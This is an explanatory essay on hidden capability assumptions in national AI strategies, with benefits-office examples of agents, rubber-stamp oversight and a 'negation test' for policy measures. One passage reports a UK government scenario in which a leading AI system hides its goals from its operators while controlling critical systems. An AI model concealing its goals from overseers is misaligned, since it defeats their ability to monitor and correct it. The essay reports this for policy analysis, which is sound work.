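# Capability assumptions in government AI strategies and how to stress-test them

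## What a capability assumption is and how to find one in a strategy

A government AI strategy is a published plan that sets out what a state wants from artificial intelligence (AI) and what the state will do over the next several years to get it. Radu (2026), in *Charting the AI Landscape*, counts more than 80 countries that released one between 2017 and mid-2025. These plans depend on *capability assumptions*, which are beliefs about what AI systems can do now, or will be able to do before the plan ends, that must be true for a policy measure to work. Drafters often leave these assumptions unwritten, so anyone who wants to examine them has to find them first.

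A strategy is usually a looser commitment than a law. *Devising a Strategic Approach to Artificial Intelligence* (Bjurman Bergman and Appaya, 2025), a World Bank handbook that draws on more than 30 national strategies, distinguishes strategy, which sets the vision and priorities, from policy, which turns them into specific rules and programmes. Some countries put their strategy through a legislative procedure, while others require only a minister's declaration. The firmer commitments tend to be in the implementation plan, which gives each action a responsible body, a timetable and a measure of success. For the financial years 2023/24 to 2027/28, for instance, Rwanda's plan schedules a skills assessment, a training programme and tax relief for employers who retrain staff, and names a lead institution for each.

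Government AI strategies commonly run for five or six years. Brazil's plan runs from 2024 to 2028, Thailand's from 2022 to 2027, and Malaysia's roadmap ran from 2021 to 2025. Bjurman Bergman and Appaya suggest that governments commit to reviewing their strategies "annually or biannually" and revising them every three to five years, but some strategies stand for longer. Mauritius adopted its strategy in 2018 and planned an update for 2026, according to the OECD, while Egypt updated its 2020 strategy in 2025. AI can change a lot in that time. When generative AI broke through in late 2022, Malaysia's roadmap still had about three of its five years to run.

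### Tools, agents and trajectories in a benefits office

Suppose a housing support office buys a program to help caseworkers decide who qualifies. The program summarises a claimant's file and, when a caseworker asks, suggests "approve" or "refuse". This is a *tool-like system*, meaning it produces an output when asked and leaves every action to a person.

Now suppose the office replaces it with software that receives the instruction "clear the backlog of standard claims". The software opens the files, writes to landlords for missing documents, looks up earnings in the tax database and orders the payments. It is an *AI agent*, a system that pursues a goal over many steps and acts on other systems or people. *Autonomy* is the degree to which a system operates without direct human oversight, and it depends on both what the agent can do and how the office sets it up. The same agent could wait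 for approval before every letter, wait only before large payments, or act without approval and report to a manager on Fridays.

A system has a *human in the loop* when a person keeps real authority over its outputs or actions. A caseworker has that authority if they have time to read the file, know enough to disagree and have the power to overturn the result. Someone who clicks "confirm" 300 times a day lacks it, even if an organisation chart shows them in the same role. *AI Scenarios 2030* (Government Office for Science, 2026) describes five imagined futures against which British officials can test their plans. In the most extreme one, people nominally sign off on strategic decisions but almost always rubber-stamp recommendations they struggle to understand.

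A *capability trajectory* is a path that AI ability might follow. The Government Office for Science uses three, in which progress has slowed, continued or taken off by 2030. After a slowdown, AI outperforms people at a minority of cognitive tasks. The office's agent would handle well-defined claims with occasional human help, but skilled caseworkers would still make better judgements on sensitive cases. If progress continues, AI matches most people at most cognitive tasks, and the agent could do most of what a caseworker working from home does. After a take-off, AI outperforms experts, including the office's best specialist in housing law, at virtually all cognitive tasks. Even the lowest capability score in the scenarios, slowdown included, represents systems substantially more capable than those of mid-2026.

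### Assumptions, forecasts, goals and values

Suppose the office's plan says "by 2029, AI will probably decide standard claims as accurately as an experienced caseworker". That is a forecast, which will turn out right or wrong and which the office may or may not act on. "We will halve waiting times by 2029" is a goal. "A person should take any decision to stop someone's benefit" is a value judgement, and no test of an AI system could refute it, since someone might hold it even if the system never made a mistake. The plan may well depend on a capability assumption that nobody wrote down, which is that a caseworker in 2029 will still be able to tell when the system is wrong.

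An assumption in this sense does not require confidence. Officials might privately see a one-in-two chance that caseworkers will still be able to catch errors in 2029, yet sign a plan that works only if they can. The categories are also hard to tell apart in real prose. "Humans will remain in charge of benefit decisions" could express a value, a promise or a prediction, and the drafter may never have decided which. The distinction matters later because the value can persist after the assumption has become false. An office may still believe that people ought to decide long after its staff have lost the practical ability to do so.

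Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the US research organisation RAND, treat forecasts as only one input to a decision. Two people who accept the same forecast may still choose differently because they want different things, face different constraints or tolerate different risks. In the report's example, a government official and a venture capitalist may weigh security risks against the benefits of innovation differently. So a disagreement about an AI strategy can be about values even when both sides argue in terms of dates and percentages.

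### Stated, implied and absent claims

Some capability claims are explicit. Finland's 2019 strategy, for example, put AI that might match or exceed people in most tasks 20 to 50 years away. Even explicit claims need careful reading. Holland Michel (2023), in *Recalibrating assumptions on AI*, a paper for the British policy institute Chatham House, wrote that some governments assume as a matter of policy that machine intelligence will keep growing until it matches or exceeds our own, and cited the UK's strategy as part of the evidence. But the sentence from the UK strategy in the footnote only calls it critical to take seriously the possibility of artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people). A government can do that without assuming that AGI will be achieved.

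A stated claim can also become an assumption when a government copies it. In a table of common misconceptions for governments to use in public information campaigns, Bjurman Bergman and Appaya describe current AI as still far from superintelligence. A ministry that based a measure running to 2030 on that description would be assuming that a remark about AI in 2025 will still be true in 2030.

A strategy does not state its implied claims, so a reader has to infer them from measures that would fail if the claims were false. A measure depends on such a claim even if nobody in the ministry ever believed it.

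Other possibilities are merely absent, meaning that no sentence mentions them and no measure depends on them. For example, the benefits office's plan might not mention AI that outperforms experts at virtually everything. Officials may have studied the possibility in another document, judged it too remote for a five-year plan, kept their planning secret, or never thought about it. Readers can't tell which from the omission alone, so they shouldn't conclude that the government has ruled such systems out.

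The first of these has happened in the UK. In June 2026 the Government Office for Science, working with the science ministry and the AI Security Institute (the state body that tests advanced models), published a scenario in which the leading AI system hides its goals from its operators while controlling critical systems. The document is marked "This is not a statement of policy" and does not estimate how likely any of its scenarios is. Someone who had read only a strategy could not have known that officials had done this work. Nor does a published scenario prove that any department has a plan for it. If a strategy doesn't mention a case, that shows only that the strategy contains no measure for it.

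### The negation test

To find the implied claims, a reader can deny things and see what breaks.

1. Pick one measure and write down what it is meant to achieve.
2. List what must be true of AI systems for the measure to achieve it.
3. Deny one item on the list and leave everything else as it was.
4. Check whether the measure would still do its job. If it would not, the item is a capability assumption. If it would, cross the item off.

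In an invented example, the benefits office's plan includes the sentence "Caseworkers will check every AI recommendation." The checks are meant to stop wrong decisions from reaching claimants, and the office has 40 caseworkers who each work seven and a half hours a day.

| Candidate belief | Denial | Does the check still stop wrong decisions? |
|---|---|---|
| The system only recommends | The system sends refusals and orders payments itself | No. The caseworker learns of a decision after it has taken effect |
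| Recommendations come slowly enough to read | The system produces 9,000 a day instead of 900 | No. The time for each file falls from 20 minutes to two |
| A caseworker can see when a recommendation is wrong | Wrong recommendations look as well argued as right ones | No. The caseworker approves both |
| The system is nearly always right | The system errs in one case in five | Yes, and the check matters more than before |
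| The office can fill its caseworker posts | Posts stay empty | No, but this belief concerns staffing and not AI |

The first three rows are capability assumptions, and the sentence in the plan mentions none of them. The third is the hardest to check. A manager can count recommendations and find out whether the software has permission to make payments, but if caseworkers miss errors, the record shows only a high approval rate, which a very good system would also produce.

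Some answers fall between yes and no. If caseworkers catch half the errors, someone has to decide how many they need to catch. The result also depends on the purpose written down at the start. If the office wants the check so that a named official is legally answerable for each decision, the measure still serves its purpose under the denial in the third row, because there would still be a name on the file. Two readers may therefore produce different lists from the same sentence. If they do, they disagree about what the measure is for, which is useful to discover early.

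A belief that fails the test may still be true, because the test shows only that the measure depends on it. Estimating how likely the belief is to prove false during the life of the plan requires evidence. Whether that would force a major change to the plan depends on the plan's other measures. If it would, the belief is a *load-bearing assumption*.

### The Chatham House paper of 2023

Holland Michel had asked governments for something close to this in April 2023. The paper reviewed national strategies, bills and technical literature, and identified four beliefs that had gone largely unchallenged in policy documents: that AI has unlimited potential to do what human intelligence does, that better AI requires more data, that states are in a race to develop and deploy it, and that developers can encode ethical principles in it. The first and fourth are capability assumptions under the definition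 used here. The other two concern the inputs AI needs and the behaviour of states.

Holland Michel accepted that any policy for a young technology involves some assumptions about what it will and will not do, and did not want governments to stop making them. The first Chatham House recommendation was that everyone involved should flag any assumption a policy rests on, then work through its consequences and the case against it. The example was a government action that succeeds only if AI performance keeps growing linearly. Officials who recognised this could run a simple negation test by considering what the policy would cost if performance flattened.

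However, the example covers only one way the belief could be wrong, and leaves out the possibility that linear growth could give way to something steeper. Holland Michel's main worry was that governments expected too much of AI. The paper's advice about labelling assumptions has held up much better than its description of AI. It described the technology as inherently limited and able to imitate only narrow parts of human intelligence, though it accepted that language models might write a passable school essay. Three years later, the Government Office for Science described systems that outperform PhD-level experts on some open-ended science questions.

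### Capability, deployment and transformation

"AI can do this" might mean that one system in a laboratory can do it, that the software in ordinary offices does it, or that enough organisations use it to have changed the economy. Sarma and colleagues distinguish these as three stages. *Capability existence* is when a system first has the ability, probably inside the company that developed it. *Operational deployment* is when the ability becomes part of widely used products or workflows. *Societal transformation* begins when the effects on productivity, labour markets, national security or geopolitics become measurable at a significant scale.

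A researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 may therefore both be right. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median forecast was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour, which also requires employers to adopt the machines. Forecasts have since moved much earlier, and Sarma and colleagues attribute the 69-year gap at least partly to the wording of the questions, so the dates deserve little weight. The gap still shows how much a forecast can change when the question is about what employers do with machines rather than what the machines can do.

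In the benefits office, different assumptions fail at different stages. The plan may assume that nobody can fake a complete claim, with payslips, a tenancy agreement and references that all match. One fraud ring with one capable system is enough to make that assumption false, perhaps years before any benefits office installs anything similar. The assumption that AI leaves every action to a person is false at the first stage as soon as agents exist anywhere, but it can remain true inside the office as long as the office buys only tool-like software. If the budget assumes that AI will not put many people out of work and onto benefits, that assumption fails at the third stage.

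Plans can also be too optimistic. The office might plan to cut a third of its caseworkers in 2028 because it expects AI to process standard claims by then. A successful laboratory demonstration in 2027 would make that belief true at the first stage, but AI still couldn't process the office's claims if its payment software could not take instructions from an agent.

The length of the gaps between stages is uncertain. When American factories electrified, sector-wide productivity gains came two to four decades after the first adoption. Sarma and colleagues warn against expecting the same delay with AI, since companies can distribute software almost instantly, ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months of launch, and sufficiently capable systems might help with their own deployment. The ChatGPT figure is weak evidence about public services, because signing up for a chatbot is a far smaller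 step than rebuilding a payments system. The possibility that AI speeds up its own adoption is harder to dismiss, because AI agents increasingly rebuild old software.

The stage also determines what a government should watch. Sarma and colleagues tie safety and security measures to the first stage, because a dangerous ability can do harm before it is widespread. They tie labour and education policy to economic effects, which leave more time to adjust. An assumption such as "AI will not do this before 2030" is therefore incomplete without the stage the date refers to. In wargames in 2024, players' policy recommendations varied greatly with how they defined AGI and how much lead time they believed they had.

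## What national AI strategies say about future capability

Almost every recent AI strategy describes the technology as advancing quickly, but few describe what it will be able to do by the time the strategy ends. Readers have to infer this from the planned measures, which mostly involve assistants, scribes and search tools, although some governments now plan openly for agents.

The UK, the US, the EU and Australia all published AI strategies in 2025 that are useful to compare. The UK Government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025) is formally an independent report, which the technology investor Matt Clifford wrote at the science secretary's request. Ministers made it government policy, and in *AI Opportunities Action Plan: One Year On* (2026) the government counted 38 of its 50 actions as met. The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), published in July, gives federal agencies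 a long list of tasks. The European Commission's *AI Continent Action Plan* (2025), published in April, is largely about computing power, data and talent, and its *Apply AI Strategy* (2025), published in October, is about adoption. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources published its *National AI Plan* (2025) in December.

The table codes each text on five questions. A text counts as mentioning agents if it uses the word or describes a system that pursues an objective on its own. A trigger is an observable event that would set off a review, so a general promise to keep the plan up to date does not count.

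| Text | Agents? | Who supervises? | Pace implied | More than one future? | Trigger for revision? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK Government, January 2025 | Yes, expected "very soon" | Sector regulators; the AI Safety Institute tests models | Rapid, and likely to continue | Yes: progress slows or continues | None tied to capability |
| UK Government, January 2026 | No | Officials who use the tools; the renamed AI Security Institute tests models | "Extraordinary speed" | No | None, but a new unit will advise on the timing of labour policy |
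| The White House, July 2025 | No, but it plans to automate military workflows | Federal evaluators, working with developers | A race, with more breakthroughs possible | Only for jobs, in a proposed research hub | None tied to capability |
| European Commission, April and October 2025 | Yes, in a list of technologies | Companies and authorities, under the AI Act | "Unprecedented" | Full impact "still unfolding" | Labour-market monitoring |
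| Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, December 2025 | No | "Human decision makers" in government; existing regulators elsewhere | Fast | AGI appears once, as a "future prospect" | Promises updates but sets no threshold |

### Where agents appear

In the plan's chapter on building British AI companies, Clifford predicts that agentic systems will arrive "very soon" and describes them as able to take an objective, "then reason, plan and act to achieve it". The chapter on public services describes no such systems. Its examples include assistants that free up to 20% of an employee's time, software that drafts forms, tools that help read chest scans, and a marking program that was 92% accurate in a pilot on the literacy work of eight- and nine-year-olds. A reader could conclude that companies will soon sell agents while government continues to buy assistants.

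The progress report a year later does not mention agents. It describes Minute, which writes up meetings for 1,000 officials in 22 local authorities; Extract, which turns planning documents into data; and a tender for an "AI augmented decision-making tool" for planners. The first aim for this tool is to halve the processing time for the simplest planning applications, which a tool-like system could do. The longer-term ambition is "near-instant decisions". A planner can't read much in that time, so either the planner approves whatever the system recommends or the system in effect decides, and the UK Government does not choose between the two.

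Searching a strategy for the word "agent" can miss its assumptions about autonomy, as the American plan shows. In it, the White House calls AI systems "essential tools" and never mentions AI agents. But it also tells the Department of Defense to list workflows for automation and, once the department has successfully automated one with AI, to make the change permanent "as quickly as practicable". A permanently automated workflow involves a good deal of autonomy.

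The European Commission lists AI agents among the technologies that Europe should develop and adopt, alongside digital twins (computer models of physical things) and small specialised models. AIwire (2025), reporting on the earlier AI Continent plan, also said that models had progressed from processing text to reasoning and agentic behaviour. This is evidence that the drafters knew about agents, but not that they had planned for them. Evidence of planning would be a measure that works differently because a system acts by itself.

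Australia's plan falls somewhere between the two. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources uses the OECD's definition of AI, under which systems "vary in their levels of autonomy", so agents fall within the plan's scope. But its measures for public services are about giving staff generative AI tools and training, and that training might not cover agents.

### Who is expected to supervise

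The Australian department wants a legal framework under which officials "remain accountable" for important decisions that AI tools help them make. That commitment contains a value (people should answer for decisions), a promise (the law will require this) and a capability assumption (AI will assist with important decisions rather than make them). If the assumption fails, the law could still hold an official accountable for a decision they did not understand.

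The White House is more candid about how hard supervision might be. Its plan describes the inner workings of the most advanced systems as "poorly understood" and says that developers often cannot explain why a model produced a particular output, which makes its behaviour hard to predict. It proposes a research programme on interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), control and resistance to attack. It also calls for the armed forces to adopt AI aggressively. Both policies could be right, but together they depend on the research producing results before the military relies on systems whose behaviour is hard to predict, and the plan gives no date for the results or for that reliance.

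In the UK and EU texts, supervision mostly means supervising companies and products. Clifford wants the AI Safety Institute to keep testing models and wants regulators funded to understand AI in their sectors. The Commission can point to the AI Act, which Henna Virkkunen, its executive vice-president for technology, called "our single rulebook for AI" (Virkkunen, in *Remarks by Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen on the Apply AI Strategy*). The Act imposes human oversight duties. A strategy can therefore omit who watches a system in daily use because a law already covers it.

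### How fast, and towards what

In most of these strategies, describing AI progress as "fast" has little effect on the proposed measures. It is hard to see which measure in the Apply AI Strategy would have to change if "unprecedented pace" were deleted from its opening. A claim about pace becomes useful to planners when it includes a specific ability and the date by which AI is expected to have it.

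The UK's AI Opportunities Action Plan, written by Matt Clifford, notes that developers trained the leading models of 2024 with 10,000 times as much computing power as those of 2019, and expects similar growth by 2029. It says that if progress continues at the rate of the previous five years, AI should be "a dominant factor in economic performance and national security" by then. The plan gives both a condition and a date for this forecast, so someone can check it in 2029.

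Clifford also considers two futures and argues that investing in AI would benefit Britain in both. If progress slows, Britain still gains from using the AI of 2025 and from having invested in infrastructure and people. If progress continues, countries with their own advanced AI industries will shape the technology, and the rest will live with decisions made elsewhere. Failing to invest would do far more harm in the second case, so Clifford calls investment a "crucial asymmetric bet".

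This is the nearest thing to a stress test in any of the four governments' texts, but it is brief. Clifford judges that underinvesting is riskier than overinvesting but does not estimate the cost of overinvesting, such as data centres left half empty after a slowdown. The text also does not consider a take-off, in which a stake in AI companies might be worth even more or might give a government little say over what the companies build. The argument for the bet does not help decide which is more likely.

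The plan's own figures are also hard to reconcile. Clifford wants the AI Research Resource, the state's pool of computing power for researchers, to grow at least twentyfold by 2030 to "keep up" with the computing power that AI work will need. But if the computing power used to train leading models grows another 10,000 times over roughly the same period, a twentyfold increase would leave the public pool about 500 times smaller relative to them than it is now. The first figure measures capacity and the second measures the total computation used in training a model, so longer training runs would explain part of the gap, but it is still very large. The target makes most sense if useful research will remain possible a long way behind the frontier. That may well be true, but it is a capability assumption that the plan does not state.

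The clearest American claim about future capability concerns rivals. The White House argues in its AI plan that, because the United States leads in AI, dangers found in American models are "likely to be a preview" of what foreign adversaries will soon have. Testing American models would therefore also help the government learn about foreign threats. If the United States does not lead, the tests can't be relied on for this, because a rival's system could have a dangerous ability that no American model has shown. The plan partly addresses this problem by also calling for evaluations of foreign models and intelligence on foreign projects.

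The American plan calls for considering several possible futures only once, in its proposal for a research hub at the Department of Labor. The hub would carry out scenario planning "for a range of potential AI impact levels" to inform education and workforce policy. The plan proposes nothing similar for defence, infrastructure or export controls.

Comparisons with older technologies also imply claims about the future. The Australian Government's *Senate Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence* response (2026) likened AI to electricity and the internet, as another general-purpose technology that can reshape productivity and public services. The comparison is reasonable as a description of how widely people might use AI. But a ministry that plans for AI by analogy with electricity assumes that AI, like electricity, won't take over human judgement.

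### What would make a government revise its plan

The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources calls its plan "a starting point" and promises to refine it as the technology develops. It will track progress using national statistics, reports on jobs and skills, and a tracker of AI adoption by businesses. These would show if fewer firms than expected had adopted AI or if workers lacked training, but not if AI had gained a capability the plan had not allowed for. Australia's new AI Safety Institute could fill this gap, since it will monitor emerging capabilities and share what it learns, but its findings would not oblige anyone to revisit the plan.

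The same plan does better on electricity. It reports that data centres used about 4 terawatt-hours from Australia's main grid in 2024, around 2% of the supply, and that the energy market operator is allowing for their consumption to triple by 2030. The department took the figure from the *Inputs, Assumptions and Scenarios Report*. Energy planners already publish their assumptions in that report, but the AI plan has no equivalent for AI.

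Clifford does include one proper trigger, with a measurement, a condition and a response, but it concerns regulators. Clifford recommends that each regulator publish a yearly account of how it has enabled innovation. If the evidence shows that regulators still lack the incentive to promote innovation, the government should consider a central body with the power to license trials that override sector rules. Clifford includes no similar trigger for AI turning out more or less capable than expected. The closest is a clause for government contracts that would require suppliers to regularly assess and adopt newer technology, which would update the software without changing the policy.

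The other governments mostly check whether they have delivered what they promised. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Continent Action Plan delivers major milestones* reports a year's progress on infrastructure, data, talent, adoption and trustworthy AI, including 19 "AI factories" (computing centres for researchers and start-ups). The White House wants regular comparisons of how American security services and their rivals use AI, so that the services can adapt. A rival's purchase of a new AI system could therefore prompt a change more easily than a new capability in AI itself.

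### Governments that plan for agents

Some governments do not assume that AI will remain a tool. In January 2026 Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published a *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, voluntary guidance for organisations that deploy agents. It advises them to limit in advance what an agent can access and do, make specific people accountable for it, and set checkpoints where a person must approve an action, especially one that is hard to reverse. It also warns that people tend to trust automated systems too much. Clifford also expects agents, but does not tell organisations what to do about them.

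China has gone further by setting numerical targets. The State Council's "AI Plus" policy of August 2025 calls for the use of new-generation smart devices, agents and similar applications to exceed 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. The targets cover devices and agents together, so China could meet them with many AI phones and few agents. Still, a government that wants agents in widespread use by 2027 almost certainly expects AI to do more than answer questions.

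Both texts make assumptions about capability. Singapore's checkpoints work only if the person at the checkpoint can judge the action. China's targets depend on agents being reliable enough for ordinary businesses and households to want them. The comparison with the other four governments is also slightly uneven, because Singapore's text is operational guidance about agents, which would be expected to mention them, and not a national strategy. A fairer comparison would cover each country's strategy, guidance and laws together.

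### The study that found no mention of AGI

The same problem affects the best-known academic finding on this subject. *AI Policies towards the AGI Challenge* (Koundouri, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2025) examined official AI documents from Australia, Canada, China, India, Israel, Japan, Norway, Russia, South Africa, the UK, the US and the EU, and reported that none of them addressed AGI. It also calculated the share of each country's text made up by each of ten keywords, including "risk", "safe", "privacy" and "ethic". "Risk" made up 0.885% of the words in the Australian text and 0.053% in the Norwegian text.

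AGI was not one of the ten keywords, so the published counts cannot confirm its absence. The counts also leave out Russia. According to the paper's abstract, AGI is not addressed, but according to its conclusion, the term does not appear. These findings differ because a strategy can discuss the idea without using the term. Clifford's plan, which was in the sample, does this when it discusses systems that match or surpass people across a range of tasks, agents that plan and act, and what five more years of such progress would do to national security.

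The choice of documents matters even more. Koundouri and colleagues selected countries whose texts were freely available online, and the texts are a mixed collection:

- For India they include a strategy from 2018 and the Information Technology Act of 2000, which Parliament passed before most people had heard of AGI.
- For Norway there is one document, a strategy from 2020.
- For the US there are two budget-office memoranda from April 2025 about how federal agencies should use and buy AI.
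- For the EU there is the AI Act, a law, and neither of the Commission's 2025 plans.
- For China there are rules on generative AI services and others on AI in weather forecasting.

The study would have reached a different answer for at least one country, Britain, if it had selected different documents. It used Clifford's plan and a bill in the House of Lords, but the 2021 British strategy that Holland Michel cited mentions AGI.

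Later texts have changed the picture slightly. Australia's plan mentions "the future prospect" of AGI in half a sentence, as something for its national security agencies to work on with partners. That mention alone would change Australia's classification in a yes-or-no count. TechBriefly's *EU AI plan* (2025) accused the Commission of having "bought into the hype" about AGI and frontier models in the AI Continent plan. That plan came out a month before Koundouri and colleagues' paper and was not in their sample. Canada published a new strategy in 2026.

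The researchers acknowledge that AGI has no settled definition, which makes it hard to judge whether a policy addresses it adequately. They suggest that lawmakers may think existing laws are enough, or that special laws can wait until AGI exists. Either is possible, but a procurement memorandum is poor evidence of what a government thinks about AGI. The study supports the narrower conclusion that in spring 2025 the official texts governing AI in these places rarely, if ever, used the term.

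### The analysis of 56 strategies

A larger study avoids some of these problems. In *How countries write their AI futures*, an article for LSE Business Review, Antoine and Chalmers scored the most recent flagship strategy from each of 56 countries on eight themes: ethics, regulation, growth, innovation, public services, data, workforce and climate. Their method compares content rather than counting keywords, so two strategies can score as similar even if they use different vocabulary. They then used the scores to sort the countries into four groups.

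The paper's main finding is that countries' strategies do not divide into American, European and Chinese models. It groups Germany with Saudi Arabia, and China with India, Japan and Singapore. The American plan is in a group that also includes Britain, Australia, Brazil and Bangladesh.

None of the eight themes concerns what AI will be able to do, so strategies with quite different expectations can end up in the same group, as those of Britain, the US and Australia did. In his plan for Britain, Clifford expects agents and considers two futures. The American plan does neither outside its labour research, and the Australian plan mentions AGI but not agents. A ninth theme for future capability might have separated them.

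The scores measure how much a text emphasises a subject, so a group's label doesn't show which side a government is on. The group that contains the US is called "Growth-oriented (Climate + Data)", although the White House plan includes a promise to reject "radical climate dogma".

Antoine and Chalmers placed the US on their map using the American plan of July 2025, and they note that using the shorter legislative recommendations of March 2026 would have put it elsewhere. They treat each country's position as a snapshot because a country can publish several AI texts for different purposes.

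### Why strategies are written this way

The best-documented reason is that governments divide AI work between departments. The Australian plan opens with a notice that it "remains distinct from" AI work by the country's defence, intelligence, national security and law enforcement agencies. It mentions AGI only once, and there it leaves the subject to those agencies. The plan says little about AGI because the industry department was not assigned the subject, so it doesn't show how much thought Australia had given to AGI. Britain likewise published its AI scenarios separately from its strategy.

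Political caution probably matters too. The Australian plan is meant to give investors "confidence and certainty", and it says workers must be confident that AI will improve their jobs. It would be awkward to tell both audiences that the technology might stall or might do most office work by 2030. The White House promises that AI will improve Americans' lives by "complementing their work—not replacing it", but a few pages later offers money to retrain people whose jobs AI has displaced. The retraining would be unnecessary if the promise were an accurate forecast, so the promise is better read as reassurance.

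The British prime minister's foreword to the UK Government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan: government response* (2025) describes AI as "already here" and not "a future revolution on the horizon". This framing is a good way to get departments to act, but it also lets a minister avoid describing what future AI will be able to do.

Officials may also distrust what AI companies say about the future, because the companies have products to sell and money to raise. Clifford's plan carefully attributes the assumption of rapid progress to investors, saying that industry is investing "at a scale that assumes capabilities will continue to grow rapidly". TechBriefly's complaint shows what a government risks by repeating the companies' language as its own. No official text says that something was left out because officials doubted the industry or feared the headlines, so the evidence for these motives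 is weaker than the evidence for departmental remits.

### The case for planning around present systems

Governments also have good reasons to base a strategy on existing AI. The White House argues that the main obstacle to benefiting from AI is slow adoption, particularly in large organisations and in sectors such as healthcare, rather than a shortage of capable models. Australia's figures support this, with 29% of regional organisations adopting AI compared with 40% in the cities. If most of the benefit of existing AI is still unrealised, a ministry can do a lot of good without knowing what AI will be like in 2030. For example, AI now assists with a third of the chest X-rays in England's health service, about 2.4 million scans, and those patients benefit however AI develops.

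Much of the law can also work without a forecast of AI capability. Australia describes its legal frameworks as "largely technology-neutral", and a Treasury review found that buyers of AI products have the same consumer protections as other buyers. A rule requiring products to be safe can be written without specifying how capable they are. A law written for a predicted kind of AI might not fit any system that people build.

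Governments are easier to hold to account for present systems than for forecasts. Anyone can check whether Extract reached every council by spring 2026, as the UK promised. A forecast may simply go out of date, as Finland's 2019 estimate for human-level AI has begun to do.

These arguments are strongest for measures that a government can change quickly. If AI makes Minute obsolete, a council can stop using it and lose little. The arguments are weaker for Clifford's 10-year commitment to computing infrastructure and for Britain's goal of training 10 million workers in AI skills by 2030. Companies and public bodies had delivered the first million courses by January 2026. The value of the other nine million depends on how much of what workers learn about AI in 2026 will still be useful with the AI of 2030.

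## The assumption that AI remains a tool

A ministry that plans for assistants and scribes assumes that AI will remain a tool. More precisely, it assumes that every AI system a measure deals with has a known purpose, acts only when someone uses it, and leaves one identifiable person responsible for each result. A pocket calculator meets all three conditions, as did the benefits office's first program, which only advised caseworkers.

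The assumption that AI remains a tool is worth splitting into three conditions: *fixed purpose*, *no independent action* and *one accountable user*. A system can meet one condition and fail another, and different policy instruments depend on different conditions. For example, a thermostat has a fixed purpose but switches the heating on without anyone asking, while a chatbot responds only when asked but can be used for almost anything.

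### Which instruments depend on which part

Procurement depends mainly on the product having a fixed purpose. A buyer writes down what the software has to do, tests bids against that description and pays if the product meets it. When the buyer chooses a general-purpose assistant, the description and the acceptance test cover only a small share of what staff could do with it. Impact assessments have the same weakness, because an official has to work out before launch whom a system will affect and how. That is feasible for a program that sorts housing claims, but very hard for one whose tasks depend on what each user types. Product-safety law also relies on the product staying roughly as it was when the maker sold it, but a supplier can replace the model behind an assistant overnight.

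Staff training tends to assume that AI does not act on its own. A course on generative AI can teach people to write a clear request, check the answer and leave out personal data, but these lessons all apply to someone asking the AI for something. A caseworker in charge of an agent that runs overnight needs to know how to set its permissions, read its logs, stop it and undo what it did. Impact assessments rely on the same assumption. If a person always reviews the output before it takes effect, the assessor has to consider bad advice but can largely ignore bad actions.

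Appeals, audits and staff discipline depend on one accountable user. A claimant who appeals against a refusal needs an official who can explain it, and an auditor needs to know who authorised a payment. The capability assumption is that the person the law holds accountable contributed to the result and could have prevented it.

### Four hard cases

The table applies the three conditions to systems that the benefits office might meet.

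| System | Fixed purpose? | No independent action? | One accountable user? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting assistant | Only on paper | Yes | Yes, whoever sends the draft |
| Agent that sends letters and updates records | Yes, though its steps vary | No | Doubtful |
| Team of agents that delegate to each other | For the team, perhaps | No | Very doubtful |
| A claimant's own agent | The office can't know | No | The claimant, who may not have read the claim |

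The drafting assistant comes closest to being a tool, but staff can put it to new uses without anyone changing the software. A caseworker given it to write letters can also paste in a claimant's statement and ask whether the story sounds plausible. The office is then using AI to judge claims, though its impact assessment covers only letters.

Some doctors already use chatbots to help make clinical decisions. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* cites a study in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for this purpose, mostly without their institutions arranging it. The newsletter *AI as Normal Technology* argues that such figures exaggerate risky use, and points to a survey in which about 12% of doctors asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024.

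The agent that sends letters is meant to clear the backlog. Suppose it writes to a landlord for a tenancy agreement, gets no reply within 14 days, marks the claim as incomplete and closes it. Each step is defensible, but no person decided to close the claim, including the manager who gave the instruction, the engineer who gave the agent access to the records, and the supplier. Public bodies already face this problem. In June 2026, the law firm Hogan Lovells' *The month in 5 bytes* (2026) included an item on government agencies adopting agents in the US, the UK, Canada and Australia.

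A team of agents can make a mistake that no single agent made alone. Suppose one agent reads claims, another calculates the award and a third orders payment. A claimant's rent is £180 a week, or £780 a month. The reading agent passes on "180" without the unit, and the calculating agent treats it as a monthly figure, so the award is based on a rent that is £600 a month too low. The payment agent then pays the amount it was given. If the office had assessed each agent separately, it might have approved all three, because the fault is in the handover between them.

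The claimant's own agent is the hardest case. Even if the office banned AI from its building, a claimant could tell a commercial agent to "get me everything I'm entitled to", and the agent could read the rules, fill in the forms, file the claim and contest any refusal. This may be very good, since some people who qualify for support never apply. But the office designed its procedures for people who find paperwork tiring. If it refuses 300 claims a month and only 30 of those claimants appeal, because an appeal takes an evening to write, agents that appeal automatically could raise the number to 300 even if no more people needed help. The courts may be seeing an early version of this. In a July 2026 keynote, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan said that AI had made it much easier to file lawsuits and so created more work for lawyers (*What will be left for us to work on?*, AI as Normal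 Technology, 2026).

None of the office's own safeguards apply to this agent, because the office did not buy it, assess it or train anyone to use it. The form probably ends with a declaration that the contents are true, which the claimant may have agreed to without reading any of it. The office could refuse claims from agents, but it would struggle to identify them, and a ban would hurt people who can't complete the form themselves. So a government can't make the tool assumption true just by buying only tools.

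### The EU AI Act and intended purpose

The European Union built its AI law around systems with a fixed purpose and then had to extend it. The Commission's April 2021 proposal for the AI Act classified systems mainly by what they were for, and the final text keeps that logic. The law firm Freshfields quotes the definition of "intended purpose" as "the use for which that system is intended by the provider", which the provider sets out in its instructions, sales materials and technical documentation. The provider is the company that develops a system or sells it under its own name, and the deployer is the organisation that uses it.

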